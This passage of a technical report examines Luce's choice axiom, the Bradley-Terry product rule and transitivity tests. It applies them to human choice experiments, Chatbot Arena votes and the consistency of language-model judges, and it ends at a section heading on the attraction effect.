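In this report, the utilities in a "random utility model" can have any joint distribution. Each draw of utilities ranks the options, so the model is equivalent to a mixture of orderings if ties have zero probability. Econometricians usually use the term more narrowly, for models that give each option a fixed utility plus noise from a specified family of distributions.

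Chawla and colleagues report that language models' choices violate strong stochastic transitivity by more than any "random utility model" can explain, but they use that term only for models with independent, identically distributed noise. Their test excludes a single scale with independent noise from one distribution. Their conclusion would be wrong in the broader sense of the term, which includes the explanation they favour, that a language model's answers come from several internally consistent orderings. They acknowledge that their method can't separate such orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

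### Why noise and disagreement look alike

Choice rates often can't show whether judges disagree or merely answer inconsistently. If 74% of judges choose A over B, there are at least three possible explanations:

- Everyone prefers A, but each judge gives the wrong answer 26% of the time.
- 80% prefer A and 20% prefer B, and each judge errs 10% of the time.
- 74% prefer A and 26% prefer B, and nobody makes mistakes.

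Asking the same judges twice can distinguish the explanations, whereas adding more judges would only measure the 74% more precisely. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, uses a formula for this. If a judge errs with probability e each time, and the errors are independent, the two answers differ when exactly one is an error, which has probability 2e(1 − e) whichever option the judge prefers. Under the three explanations, we would expect 38%, 18% and none of the judges, respectively, to change their answers.

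Repeating a pair also separates the 600 judges with fixed rankings from 600 judges who flip coins. Both groups satisfy Luce's axiom with equal strengths for every option, but the judges with fixed rankings never change their answers, while the coin-flippers change theirs half the time.

The formula requires the judge's preference to stay the same between the two questions, and the judge must not repeat the earlier answer from memory. Birnbaum's design therefore puts both questions in the same block of trials and separates them with unrelated trials.

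These requirements are harder to meet with a language model. If a new ordering is selected for each conversation, a changed answer could be either an error or a change of ordering. Asking both questions in one conversation might keep the ordering fixed, but the model can then see its first answer, so its second is no longer independent evidence.

### Do individual people have consistent orderings?

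Psychologists have argued over this problem for decades. In 1969, Amos Tversky published an experiment with five gambles, in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in equal steps while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Someone who ignores small differences in the chance of winning will choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles. But the same person may notice the larger difference between the two extreme gambles and choose the one more likely to win, which completes a cycle. From 18 volunteers, Tversky selected eight who seemed prone to this and had them choose from each pair 20 times. He concluded from violations of weak stochastic transitivity that some of them had preferences that were themselves circular, or intransitive.

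Regenwetter and colleagues reject that inference. Like the adviser, a person may have a consistent ordering at every moment, but not always the same one. They argue that researchers should test the triangle inequalities instead, because mixtures of orderings must satisfy them. In Tversky's data, six of the eight people broke at least one triangle inequality, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin.

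The researchers then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles and 20 choices per pair. Only two of the 54 data sets violated the inequalities significantly, about as many as chance would produce, and both came from the same student. A weak test could also have found this few violations, so the researchers simulated choices from 1,000 sets of probabilities that no mixture of orderings allows. The test rejected 77% of these sets.

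Other researchers have used the same method to separate unstable preferences from intransitive ones. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, patients with damage to a lower, central part of the frontal lobes chose 15 times from each pair of items. Their choices varied but were still compatible with a mixture of orderings.

Birnbaum agrees that weak stochastic transitivity is the wrong test, but argues that the triangle inequality has a similar flaw. Suppose a person answers all three pairwise questions in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and in the other 34 they reverse all three answers. Their answers form a cycle in every round, yet each rate is 0.66, so the sum is 1.98 and the person passes. To detect the cycles, a researcher has to examine the answers from each round together. Regenwetter and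 his co-authors instead analysed the rate for each pair and assumed that a person's answers were independent of one another.

Later analyses also found more violations. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) summarises Bayesian analyses of several replications of Tversky's experiment. The analyses found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for more than 20% of participants, and against the triangle inequalities for about a quarter. A cycle in someone's majority choices doesn't prove that their preferences are intransitive, because their ordering may change from one choice to the next. But for that quarter, even a changing ordering explains the choices poorly.

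## Testing pairwise comparisons for cycles and mismatched odds

Pairwise choices are the easiest data to get for testing Luce's axiom, because developers already collect them in large numbers. The most obvious violation is a cycle in the majority choices. A judge can also violate the product rule when its majority choices form a consistent order.

### Why it is enough to check triples

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of a over b are v(a)/v(b). Around any three options, the odds therefore multiply to

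[v(a)/v(b)] × [v(b)/v(c)] × [v(c)/v(a)] = 1,

because each strength appears once above the line and once below it. Write ℓ(ab) for the log-odds of a over b. The rule then becomes a sum:

ℓ(ab) + ℓ(bc) + ℓ(ca) = 0.

The converse also holds if judges have compared every pair and no option wins every time. Pick any option r, give it a utility of zero, and give every other option a the utility u(a) = ℓ(ar). For any two options a and b, the rule applied to a, b and r gives ℓ(ab) + ℓ(br) + ℓ(ra) = 0. Swapping the options in a pair only flips the sign, so

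ℓ(ab) = ℓ(ar) − ℓ(br) = u(a) − u(b),

which is the Bradley-Terry model. The proof uses only the triples that contain r. Fifty options form 19,600 triples, but if the rule holds exactly on the 1,176 that contain r, it holds on all the others too.

Checking triples can miss violations of Luce's axiom when some pairs were never compared. Suppose judges compare a with b, b with c, c with d and d with a, and the option named first wins 60% of the time in each pair. No three options have all been compared with one another, so there is no triple to check, but the odds around the loop multiply to about 5 instead of the 1 that the axiom requires. Testing such data requires Alós-Ferrer and Mihm's condition on loops of any length, which Xing (2026) also proves for pairwise log-odds in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*.

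### An ordering without a scale

Suppose a beats b 70% of the time, and b beats c 70% of the time. Each result corresponds to odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, so the product rule requires odds of 5.44 for a over c, or a rate of 84.5%. If judges choose a over c only 60% of the time, the log-odds are 0.41, which is 1.29 nats below the predicted 1.69.

The majority still ranks a first, b second and c third. The product rule allows only one value for the third pair, while the weaker conditions from the previous section allow ranges of values.

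| Condition, given 70% for a over b and for b over c | Rates it allows for a over c |
|---|---|
| Product rule | 84.5% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | 70% or more |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 50% or more |
| Some mixture of orderings | 40% or more |

At 60%, the data fail the first two conditions but meet the last two. A reward model could still rank the three responses in the majority's order. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some reward matches the majority on every pair if and only if the majority choices contain no Condorcet cycle. For the reward to match the rates as well, the data must satisfy the product rule.

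### Splitting the log-odds into a scale and a cyclic part

The Hodge decomposition splits a table of log-odds into a part that a single utility scale explains and a cyclic part. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced it to the study of rankings. The method finds the utilities whose differences best fit the observed log-odds by least squares and assigns the remainder to the cyclic part.

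When judges have compared every pair equally often, an option's utility is the sum of its log-odds against all the others, divided by the total number of options. In the example, a's utility is (0.85 + 0.41)/3 = 0.42, b's is zero and c's is −0.42.

| Pair | Log-odds | Scale part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| b over c | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| c over a | −0.41 | −0.84 | 0.43 |
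| Sum around the loop | 1.29 | 0 | 1.29 |

The sum of the squared log-odds equals the sum of the squares of the two parts, so we can calculate each part's share of the total. Here the cyclic part makes up 35%. The scale part alone predicts rates of 60%, 60% and 70%, but the actual rates are 70%, 70% and 60%.

Preferences can have a cyclic part without forming a cycle. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, explain that preferences become intransitive when the cyclic part dominates the scale part. In the table, the scale favours a over c by 0.84, which exceeds the cyclic part of 0.43, so the majority still chooses a. If the majority chose c instead, with a winning only 40% of the time, the cyclic part would grow to 0.70 and the scale's advantage for a over c would shrink to 0.29.

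In real data the cyclic part is never exactly zero. Fifty options give 1,225 pairwise log-odds. A single scale accounts for only 49 degrees of freedom and the cyclic part has the other 1,176, so most of the random error in the rates ends up in the cyclic part. Using the formal tests in a later section, a researcher has to show that the cyclic part is larger than sampling error would produce.

When some pairs are missing, a third, "harmonic" part can appear, which covers loops that no set of triples fills, such as the ring of four. Okahara and colleagues warn that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to wins and losses does not in general recover the scale part. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fit instead minimises an average error in the predicted probabilities, weighted towards pairs that judges compare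 more often. Two datasets with the same choice rates can therefore produce different rewards if the product rule fails.

### Human votes on Chatbot Arena

The largest test of the product rule on human judgements uses votes between language models. Bakshi and colleagues analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They expected the rule to fail for close relatives, such as two versions of one model, and sorted the pairs by family before looking at any votes. They then allowed the log-odds to be

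ℓ(ab) = k × [u(a) − u(b)],

with k fixed at 1 for unrelated models and free to differ for relatives. The Bradley-Terry model requires k to be 1 everywhere.

Dropping ties left 1.14 million votes on 2,650 model pairs. The estimate of k was 1.37 for versions of the same model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against the same other models implied 60.3%, a gap of 0.19 nats in log-odds.

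Shared noise would explain this. If two models write alike, much of the noise cancels when voters compare them, so the same difference in utility produces a more lopsided vote. Differences between voters could have the same effect, and the researchers say that Arena data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The result also holds without the fitted scores. For each pair, the researchers compared the direct log-odds with the log-odds implied by shared opponents. The slope between the two was 0.99 for unrelated models, close to the 1 that the product rule requires, and 1.28 for versions of the same model. The treatment of ties mattered more, because voters also called more ties between versions of the same model. Counting each tie as half a win for each side cut the estimate for these pairs to 1.19. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave estimates between 1.15 and 1.24. Correcting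 for the effect barely changes the order of the leaderboard.

Xing also found a cyclic part in Arena votes that was larger than sampling noise, but suggests a different cause. Voters who are short of time may overlook a real difference between two answers, which would pull the odds towards even. Suppose the true utility gaps between three answers are 1, 1 and 2, and voters notice the first two in full but only 40% of the third. The log-odds are then 1, 1 and 0.8. Every majority favours the better answer, but no single utility scale fits, because the third value would have to be 2. However, Bakshi and colleagues point out that limited attention should make votes between near-copies that are hard to tell apart less decisive, and they found the reverse.

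Arena votes compare models across many prompts, while a reward model compares responses to one prompt. Pooling over prompts can make the product rule fail for models even if it holds for the responses to each prompt.

### Language models that answer the same questions many times

Asking a language model the same question repeatedly avoids that problem, because the researcher can hold the choice fixed. Chawla and colleagues gave four tasks to seven models with publicly available weights. The models had to choose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two US cities had more people, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on the ethics of self-driving cars. Each task had 50 items, and each model compared all 1,225 pairs many times.

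To guard against superficial effects, the researchers used four wordings of each question, showed each pair in both orders and labelled the options with random letters. GPT-OSS 20B still produced cycles. In one, it chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

The main statistic measures how far win rates fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. For every three items, ordered by average win rate, it takes the amount by which the first item's win rate against the third falls below the larger of the other two pairs' rates, or zero if it doesn't fall below. The 70–70–60 example has a shortfall of 10 percentage points. The researchers then averaged the shortfalls over all triples.

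Sampling error alone would produce some shortfall. To estimate how much, they assumed that the chance of one item beating another is a non-decreasing function of the difference between the items' average win rates. They fitted the function to the data without assuming logistic or normal noise, then simulated 1,000 datasets from it and compared the simulated shortfalls with the real one.

In nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones. This held when the test was repeated separately for each wording and order, so mixing prompts or positions can't be the whole explanation. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas.

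#### How many orderings?

To see whether several orderings could explain the answers, the researchers fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. For each answer, the mixture first selects one of up to five sets of utilities. It then chooses at random with probability α and follows the selected utilities otherwise, so that within a component

P(a beats b) = α/2 + (1 − α) σ(u(a) − u(b)).

The random choices represent cases in which a model refuses to decide or picks either option with equal probability. They keep even a single component from being quite a Luce scale. If 20% of choices are random (α = 0.2), no option can win more than 90% of the time, however large the utility gap, and this cap breaks the product rule.

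The researchers report an effective number of components, which gives less weight to rare ones. Two equally common components give a value of 2. People's answers in the Moral Machine data split into components of 59%, 26% and 15%, which give a value of about 2.6. The largest reflects a preference for protecting children and pregnant women, and the next reflects a preference for protecting people of high status, such as doctors and executives. These data came from many people, so the components may represent groups with different values.

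Models' answers also split into conflicting rankings on questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in components with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in the main component. The researchers interpreted this as persistent confusion about particular cities.

The mixture also matched or beat a single component in most cases when predicting held-out pairs, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. But the fit uses only the number of wins for each pair, so the researchers cannot tell whether two answers came from the same ordering, and correlated noise could also explain the results. In simulations, the method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five.

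#### Why one ordering can suffice and the test still fail

If several orderings caused the shortfalls, we would expect large shortfalls where the fit had many components and none where it had one. The results don't follow that pattern.

| Model and task | Effective number of components | Typical excess shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, moral dilemmas | 4.89 | 7.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, moral dilemmas | 3.86 | 2.6 |
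| Gemma 4 31B, jokes | 3.12 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B, moral dilemmas | 1.00 | 3.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 1.00 | 7.7 |

The two methods give different results partly because they test different things. A count of one means that a second ordering of all 50 items would not improve the fit enough to justify including it, but the first ordering may still fit poorly. If a model treats certain pairs oddly, for example because two items resemble each other, its choices can violate strong stochastic transitivity without forming a second ordering.

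The random letters may also have created cycles or mismatched odds. According to the published algorithm, the researchers drew two letters for each pair and kept them attached to the same items in every wording and order. If a model tended to choose the letter B over the letter Q, the item labelled B would have an advantage in all of that pair's comparisons. Testing each wording and order separately would not remove this advantage, but drawing new letters for every question would.

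Finally, the simulations only approximate the hypothesis of a single scale. Suppose a perfect Bradley-Terry judge assigns five items utilities of 6, 3, 1, 0 and −1. The first item beats the second 95% of the time, and their average win rates differ by 27 percentage points. The third beats the fifth only 88% of the time, although their average win rates differ by 33 points. No non-decreasing function of the difference can reproduce both rates, so even this judge would not fit the null model exactly. Chawla and colleagues derive their approximation for utilities that are close together.

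The shortfalls are still too widespread to support the idea that these models have one scale with independent noise. But several orderings can't explain the shortfalls where the mixture has a single component.

### Cycle rates in language-model judges

Studies of language-model judges usually report a simpler measure, the share of triples in which the judge's answers form a cycle. This share is weak evidence about the product rule, because a noisy judge whose choices fit a single utility scale exactly also produces cycles. For example, a judge that picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 84.5% of the time satisfies the product rule. If it answers each pair once, independently, its answers form a cycle 15% of the time. A judge that picks between the options with equal probability produces cycles 25% of the time.

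Direction is more informative. Multiplying out the product rule gives

p(ab) × p(bc) × p(ca) = p(ba) × p(cb) × p(ac),

so under the Bradley-Terry model, circles in the two directions are equally common, at 7.6% each in the example. With 60% in place of 84.5%, they occur 19.6% and 5.4% of the time. A researcher who can put the same three questions to a judge many times should therefore count the two directions separately.

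#### Consistency among households and patients

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) counted cycles in the choices of three small models with seven or eight billion parameters. The models judged which of two households needed homeless services more, or which of two emergency patients staff should see first. The data covered 1,584 households in St. Louis, in three groups, and 500 hospital visits. The models compared about 40% of the pairs in each set.

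The researchers used the coefficient of consistency, which Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced in 1940:

ζ = 1 − (number of circular triples)/(largest possible number).

In a large set, at most about a quarter of the triples can be circular, so ζ is roughly 1 minus four times the circular share. The models scored between 0.79 and 0.93, so about 2% to 5% of their triples were circular.

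The researchers also argue that the models' errors don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, because the circular share stayed constant as the number of items grew, while in their simulated Bradley-Terry judge it fell quickly. The comparison can't support this conclusion because the number of items was varied differently in the two cases. For the real data, they drew random subsets of the same households or patients, and a random subset has the same circular share on average as the full set, whatever the judge. In the simulation, each added item made the scale longer, so most triples came to contain items that were far apart and easy to order.

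Their other finding is sounder. Llama 3 8B was the most consistent model on all four datasets, but Qwen 2.5 7B's rankings agreed best from one run to the next, even though it was the least consistent on three of the four. A judge can give the same circular answers every time, so repeatability alone can't show that its rankings come from a single utility scale.

#### Position bias

The order in which a judge sees two responses can also produce cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers to instructions from AlpacaEval, a common chatbot benchmark. They used the probabilities each judge assigned to its two possible verdicts, averaged over both orders of the answers, so random sampling of the verdicts could not have caused the cycles they found.

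GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive for 4.0% of instructions when the three models it judged differed clearly in quality, and for 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates were between 21% and 23% throughout, close to what random verdicts would produce. Reversing the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts for more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where order made no difference, so position bias was not the only cause.

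The researchers also tested the product rule. They predicted the probability for a third pair from the log-odds for the other two, then compared this prediction with the actual probability. The average deviation was about twice as large for GPT-3.5-Turbo. After averaging over instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among 20 models contained no cycles, but some odds were still inconsistent. It rated itself level with GPT-4o and chose GPT-4o over Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The product rule therefore predicts that it would also choose itself over Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time, a log-odds mismatch of 0.19 nats.

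Averaging probabilities over the two presentation orders can itself create a mismatch. Suppose a judge's true log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C, and the judge adds 3 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. The averaged probabilities are 55.1%, 55.1% and 63.1%, but the product rule predicts 60.0% for A over C. Averaging the log-odds instead removes the bias and recovers 1, 1 and 2. Tests of the product rule should therefore estimate the log-odds for each order separately before combining them.

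#### Comparing the reported rates

Two other studies report similar figures. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) had Llama 3 models judge responses from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, two datasets for training reward models.

| Judge | Triples with circular preferences | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | Xu and colleagues |
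| GPT-4o | 4.7% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Llama 4 | 12.2% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8% | *Pairwise or Pointwise?* |

The rates depend on the responses being compared as well as the judge, since closely matched responses produce more cycles. All of these judges are also much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so their rates may overstate the problem for current judges.

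Some published figures look far worse because they use a different measure. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, which is the share of responses that belong to some group linked by cycles. Suppose a judge ranks 14 responses perfectly, except that it prefers the worst to the best. That one verdict links all 14 responses in cycles, so the figure would be 100%, although only 12 of the 364 triples would be circular.

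Yu and colleagues also removed the verdicts that caused cycles, about a fifth of the total, and trained a smaller judge on the rest. The smaller judge became much more consistent, with its figure falling from 64% to 51%, but its agreement with human judges rose by only 0.6%.

### Human labels collected for training

No published study appears to test the product rule on the human labels that developers collect specifically to train reward models. Papers on training often state that such preferences are intransitive, but they cite evidence from other sources. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) cites Tversky's 1969 gambles and another choice experiment from 2017. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a procedure for correcting or down-weighting labels that form cycles, and cites earlier work for the claim that human preferences are often intransitive. Arena votes and Moral Machine answers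 are also human judgements, but people gave them to compare models and to settle moral dilemmas.

The usual format of the data makes a test difficult. A prompt with only two responses has no triple to check. If annotators rank four responses or score each one, the pairs that developers extract from a single ranking or set of scores can never form a cycle, even if the annotators would have produced one by comparing the responses two at a time. Even when annotators vote separately on each pair of three responses, one vote per pair gives almost no information about the odds.

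Some datasets would satisfy the product rule because of how they were built. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two separate sources, such as a strong model and a weak one. Suppose the strong model writes A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the weak one writes them with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and the developer always labels the strong model's response as the better one. A beats B in 18% of all records and loses to it in 6%, so the odds of A over B are 3. The odds of B over C are 5, and the odds of A over C are 15, which equals 3 × 5 as the rule requires. No one compared the responses, so the perfect scale reflects how the developer assembled the pairs.

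A proper test would need several responses to each prompt, every pair shown separately, and many independent votes on each pair. It would also need a record of who gave each vote, so researchers could distinguish disagreement between annotators from inconsistency within one annotator.

### What pairs cannot show

If pairwise choices break the product rule, Luce's axiom is false for those judges, because a single scale would have to fit the pairs as well as the larger choice sets. Passing the test is much weaker evidence for the axiom, because ten options form only 45 pairs, and the 968 larger choice sets remain untested.

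In the earlier example of "dog", "cat" and "feline", every pair ties, so the product rule holds exactly. The fitted scale predicts that each message will get a third of the choices when people see all three, but the actual shares are 50, 25 and 25 per cent. Collecting more pairwise votes would not reveal this error, because the scale already predicts every pair correctly.

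## Adding an option to the choice: evidence from people

To test whether a third option changes the odds between two others, researchers first measure the odds of a over b when people choose between just those two. Then they add c and measure the odds again, leaving out everyone who chooses c. Under Luce's axiom, the log-odds should not change.

Researchers can ask the same people to choose from two options and from three, but people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would hide any effect of the added option. Showing two options to one random group and three to another avoids this but takes more people.

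Any shift violates Luce's axiom, but only a violation of regularity, in which a or b gains share when c arrives, also rules out every mixture of orderings. Suppose c takes a share q of all choices. If a's share cannot rise, the log-odds of a over b can increase by at most

ln[P(b)/(P(b) − q)],

where P(b) is b's share before c arrived. If a and b start level and c takes 30% of the choices, regularity allows a shift of up to 0.92 nats. If c takes only 2%, it allows 0.04. An option that almost nobody chooses therefore makes the most sensitive test of regularity.

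Experiments on people have concentrated on three kinds of added option.

| Added option | Reported effect | Luce's axiom | Could a mixture of orderings explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A near-copy of b | Similarity: b loses more than a | Fails | Yes |
| A decoy that is worse than b in at least one respect and better in none, but better than a in at least one | Attraction: b gains on a | Fails | Not if b's own share rises |
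| An extreme option that leaves b in the middle | Compromise: b gains on a | Fails | Not if b's own share rises |

### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the best-known objection to the axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book. In his example, someone choosing a record picks a Debussy quartet over a Beethoven symphony three times out of five. A second recording of the symphony, which they like as much as the first, is then added to the choice. The three records have strengths of 3, 2 and 2, so under Luce's axiom the chance of choosing Debussy falls from 3/5 to 3/7. The axiom therefore predicts that a listener who favoured Debussy will now probably choose Beethoven, just because there is a second recording of the symphony.

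Later writers changed the example to transport, and *Debreu's choice model* presents that version. Suppose 60% of commuters drive and 40% take a blue bus. The bus company then paints half of its buses red. Luce's axiom predicts that 43% will drive and 29% will take each colour of bus, so 17% of all commuters would switch from driving to the bus because half the buses changed colour. With ten colours of bus, the axiom predicts that only 13% would still drive.

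We would expect the car to keep its 60% and the buses to get 20% each. The odds of choosing the car over the blue bus would double from 1.5 to 3, a shift of 0.69 nats. As with "dog", "cat" and "feline", neither original option's share rises, so a mixture of orderings can still explain the choices. In 1963, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak tested Debreu's idea on choices between gambles. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) reports that those choices violated the proportions Luce's axiom predicts but satisfied regularity.

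### Similarity and elimination by aspects

In Luce's theory, people convert everything they compare into what Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995) call a "common currency", namely utility. Tversky proposed a theory in 1972 that does without one. In elimination by aspects, nobody adds up the value of an option. Each option has a set of aspects, such as "costs under $5" or "is a bus", and each aspect has a weight. The chooser then proceeds as follows:

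1. Ignore any aspect that all the remaining options share, since it can't separate them.
2. Pick one of the other aspects at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Discard every option that lacks it.
4. Repeat until one option remains, or toss a coin if the remaining options are identical.

Suppose the car's aspects have a total weight of 6 and each bus's aspects have a total weight of 4, which produces the 60–40 split between the car and one bus. Suppose also that the two buses share aspects of weight 3 and each has its own aspect of weight 1. The weights then total 6 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 11. The chooser has a 6 in 11 chance of starting with one of the car's aspects and taking the car, and a 3 in 11 chance of starting with an aspect the buses share, which eliminates the car and leaves an even choice between the buses.

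| What the buses have in common | Car | Blue bus | Red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Luce's axiom) | 42.9% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Aspects of weight 3 out of 4 | 54.5% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Everything | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The theory also predicts that pairwise choices will violate the product rule. If the blue bus's own aspect has a weight of 1.5 instead of 1, the blue bus beats the car 43% of the time and the red bus beats it 40% of the time, so the product rule predicts that blue will beat red 53% of the time. The theory predicts 60%, because the aspects the buses share don't affect the choice between them, so only the weights of 1.5 and 1 matter. In Chatbot Arena votes, contests between versions of one model were likewise more lopsided than those versions' results against other models implied.

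Tversky tested Luce's axiom on three tasks. People judged which square contained more dots, chose between college applicants with different scores for intelligence and motivation, or chose between gambles. They chose from pairs and from sets of three, and each set of three contained two similar options and one that differed from both. For the dots, the three-way choices roughly matched what the axiom predicted from the pairwise choices. For applicants and gambles, the dissimilar option was chosen more often than the axiom predicted, because the two similar options took choices from each other.

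Each run through the elimination steps amounts to following one ranking of the options, so the theory is a random utility model and its predictions satisfy regularity. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) show that it is a type of logit model in which people maximise utility when they select the next aspect rather than an option.

### A decoy that almost nobody chooses

Luce wrote in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not refuted. Huber and colleagues refuted it five years later in an experiment with 153 business students and six kinds of product. In one choice, a six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while its competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The decoy cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40, so it was plainly worse than the first beer, the "target", but still cheaper than the competitor.

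Only about 2% of choices went to decoys, but adding one raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. The target's share rose by 13 points with decoys that matched its strength and were even worse on its weakness, like the $1.80 beer with a rating of 40. It rose by only 4 points with decoys that matched its weakness and were priced between the two beers.

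The researchers also had 93 of the students choose again two weeks later with the decoys removed. They chose the target 53% of the time, compared with 56% when the decoy was present. That is a log-odds shift of 0.20 nats in the target's favour, when regularity would have allowed at most 0.04. This evidence is weak, however. Of the choices that switched to or from the target, 59% were for the target when the decoy was present, which was only marginally significant, and students who remembered their first answers may have repeated them.

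Huber and colleagues also offered an explanation for why earlier experiments had found no violations. When the added option is a serious competitor, it draws so many choices away from the others that the loss outweighs any boost to one of them.

In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) repeated the test with new products and 372 students, placing the decoy next to each option in turn.

| Beers on offer | $1.90 beer, quality 65 | $2.80 beer, quality 75 | Log-odds of the $1.90 beer over the $2.80 beer |
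|---|---|---|---|
| These two | 31% | 69% | −0.80 |
| Plus a $2.20 beer, quality 65 | 43% | 55% | −0.25 |
| Plus a $3.10 beer, quality 75 | 19% | 77% | −1.40 |

Each decoy helped the beer it resembled, one by 0.55 nats and the other by 0.60. Simonson's explanation is that people who can't decide look for a reason, and "this one is clearly better than that one" is a reason that doesn't depend on taste. He told half the students that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for a justification. The decoys' effect on these students was 17 percentage points larger, on average across the four brands.

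People might also learn something about the market from a decoy, which would make a shift in their choices sensible. Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, tried to rule this out by having everyone study five microwave ovens before choosing. Of the people who then chose between an Emerson and a Panasonic, 43% took the Panasonic. When a larger Panasonic with a much smaller discount was also available, 60% took the original Panasonic, 27% the Emerson and 13% the larger model. The log odds of choosing the original Panasonic over the Emerson rose by 1.08 nats. With 60 people in each group, the rise in the original Panasonic's share was only just significant on a one-tailed test.

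### The pull of the middle

In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when it is the middle one in the set, even if no option is inferior to another. Simonson asked students to choose between calculators that differed in their number of functions and their chance of needing a repair within two years. Calculators with more functions had a higher risk. When the options had 16, 24 and 32 functions, 26% of students chose the 16-function calculator. When the options had 8, 16 and 24, so that the 16-function calculator was in the middle, 48% chose it. Across five product categories, options did 17.5 percentage points better on average as the middle option, and the difference was significant in nine of 11 cases.

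Most of these results violate Luce's axiom but don't test regularity, because one extreme option replaced another. Even when an experimenter simply adds an extreme option, it takes choices from the middle option, so the middle option's share can fall even as it rises relative to that of the opposite extreme. Simonson therefore defined the effect by relative share. A mixture of orderings could produce such a relative gain if the people who switched to the new extreme had mostly preferred the opposite extreme to the middle. That would be an odd pattern of taste, but it is consistent with regularity.

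Simonson avoided the problem by describing an option that nobody could choose. Students compared a well-kept apartment 11 miles away with a shabbier one 6 miles away, and 50% chose the nearer one. When the list also included a still shabbier apartment 1 mile away, marked as unavailable, 66% chose the one 6 miles away. Nobody could choose the unavailable apartment, so students with fixed rankings would have split evenly both times. The shift of 0.66 nats in the log odds is hard to explain unless the extra apartment changed how some students compared the other two.

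Models in which utility depends on the choice set can represent all three effects. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each option a base utility, then adds a term for each other option present, for each pair of other options, and so on. A decoy adds a positive term to its target, a near-copy adds a negative one, and two extremes together add a positive term to the option between them. But with enough terms such a model can fit any choice probabilities, so a good fit does not show that anyone's valuation changed. In the commuter example, the model would assign the blue bus a lower utility when the red bus is added, although the commuters like the blue bus as much as before.

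### Where the axiom has held

Luce reviewed two decades of research in 1977 and concluded that the axiom holds only under delicate conditions, but that complex theories in economics and sociology might still need such a simple approximation. Some of the best early support came from speech perception. In 1957, Frank Clarke had listeners identify syllables through noise, choosing from either a large set of possible syllables or a smaller one. He could predict their errors with the smaller set from their errors with the larger one by assuming that the ratios between response probabilities stayed the same. Tversky's dots are a similar case. Both tasks had a right answer and gave people little reason to weigh one attribute against another.

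The failures don't establish a general rule either. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, observe that most demonstrations involve just three items and two choice sets, a pair and the full three, and that the known effects often conflict in direction and size. For example, adding a slightly worse version of b should hurt b through the similarity effect, because the two are alike, but help b through the attraction effect, because the new option is a decoy. We can't work out from these experiments which way the odds will move among ten options of varying quality and similarity.

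### The dispute over the attraction effect

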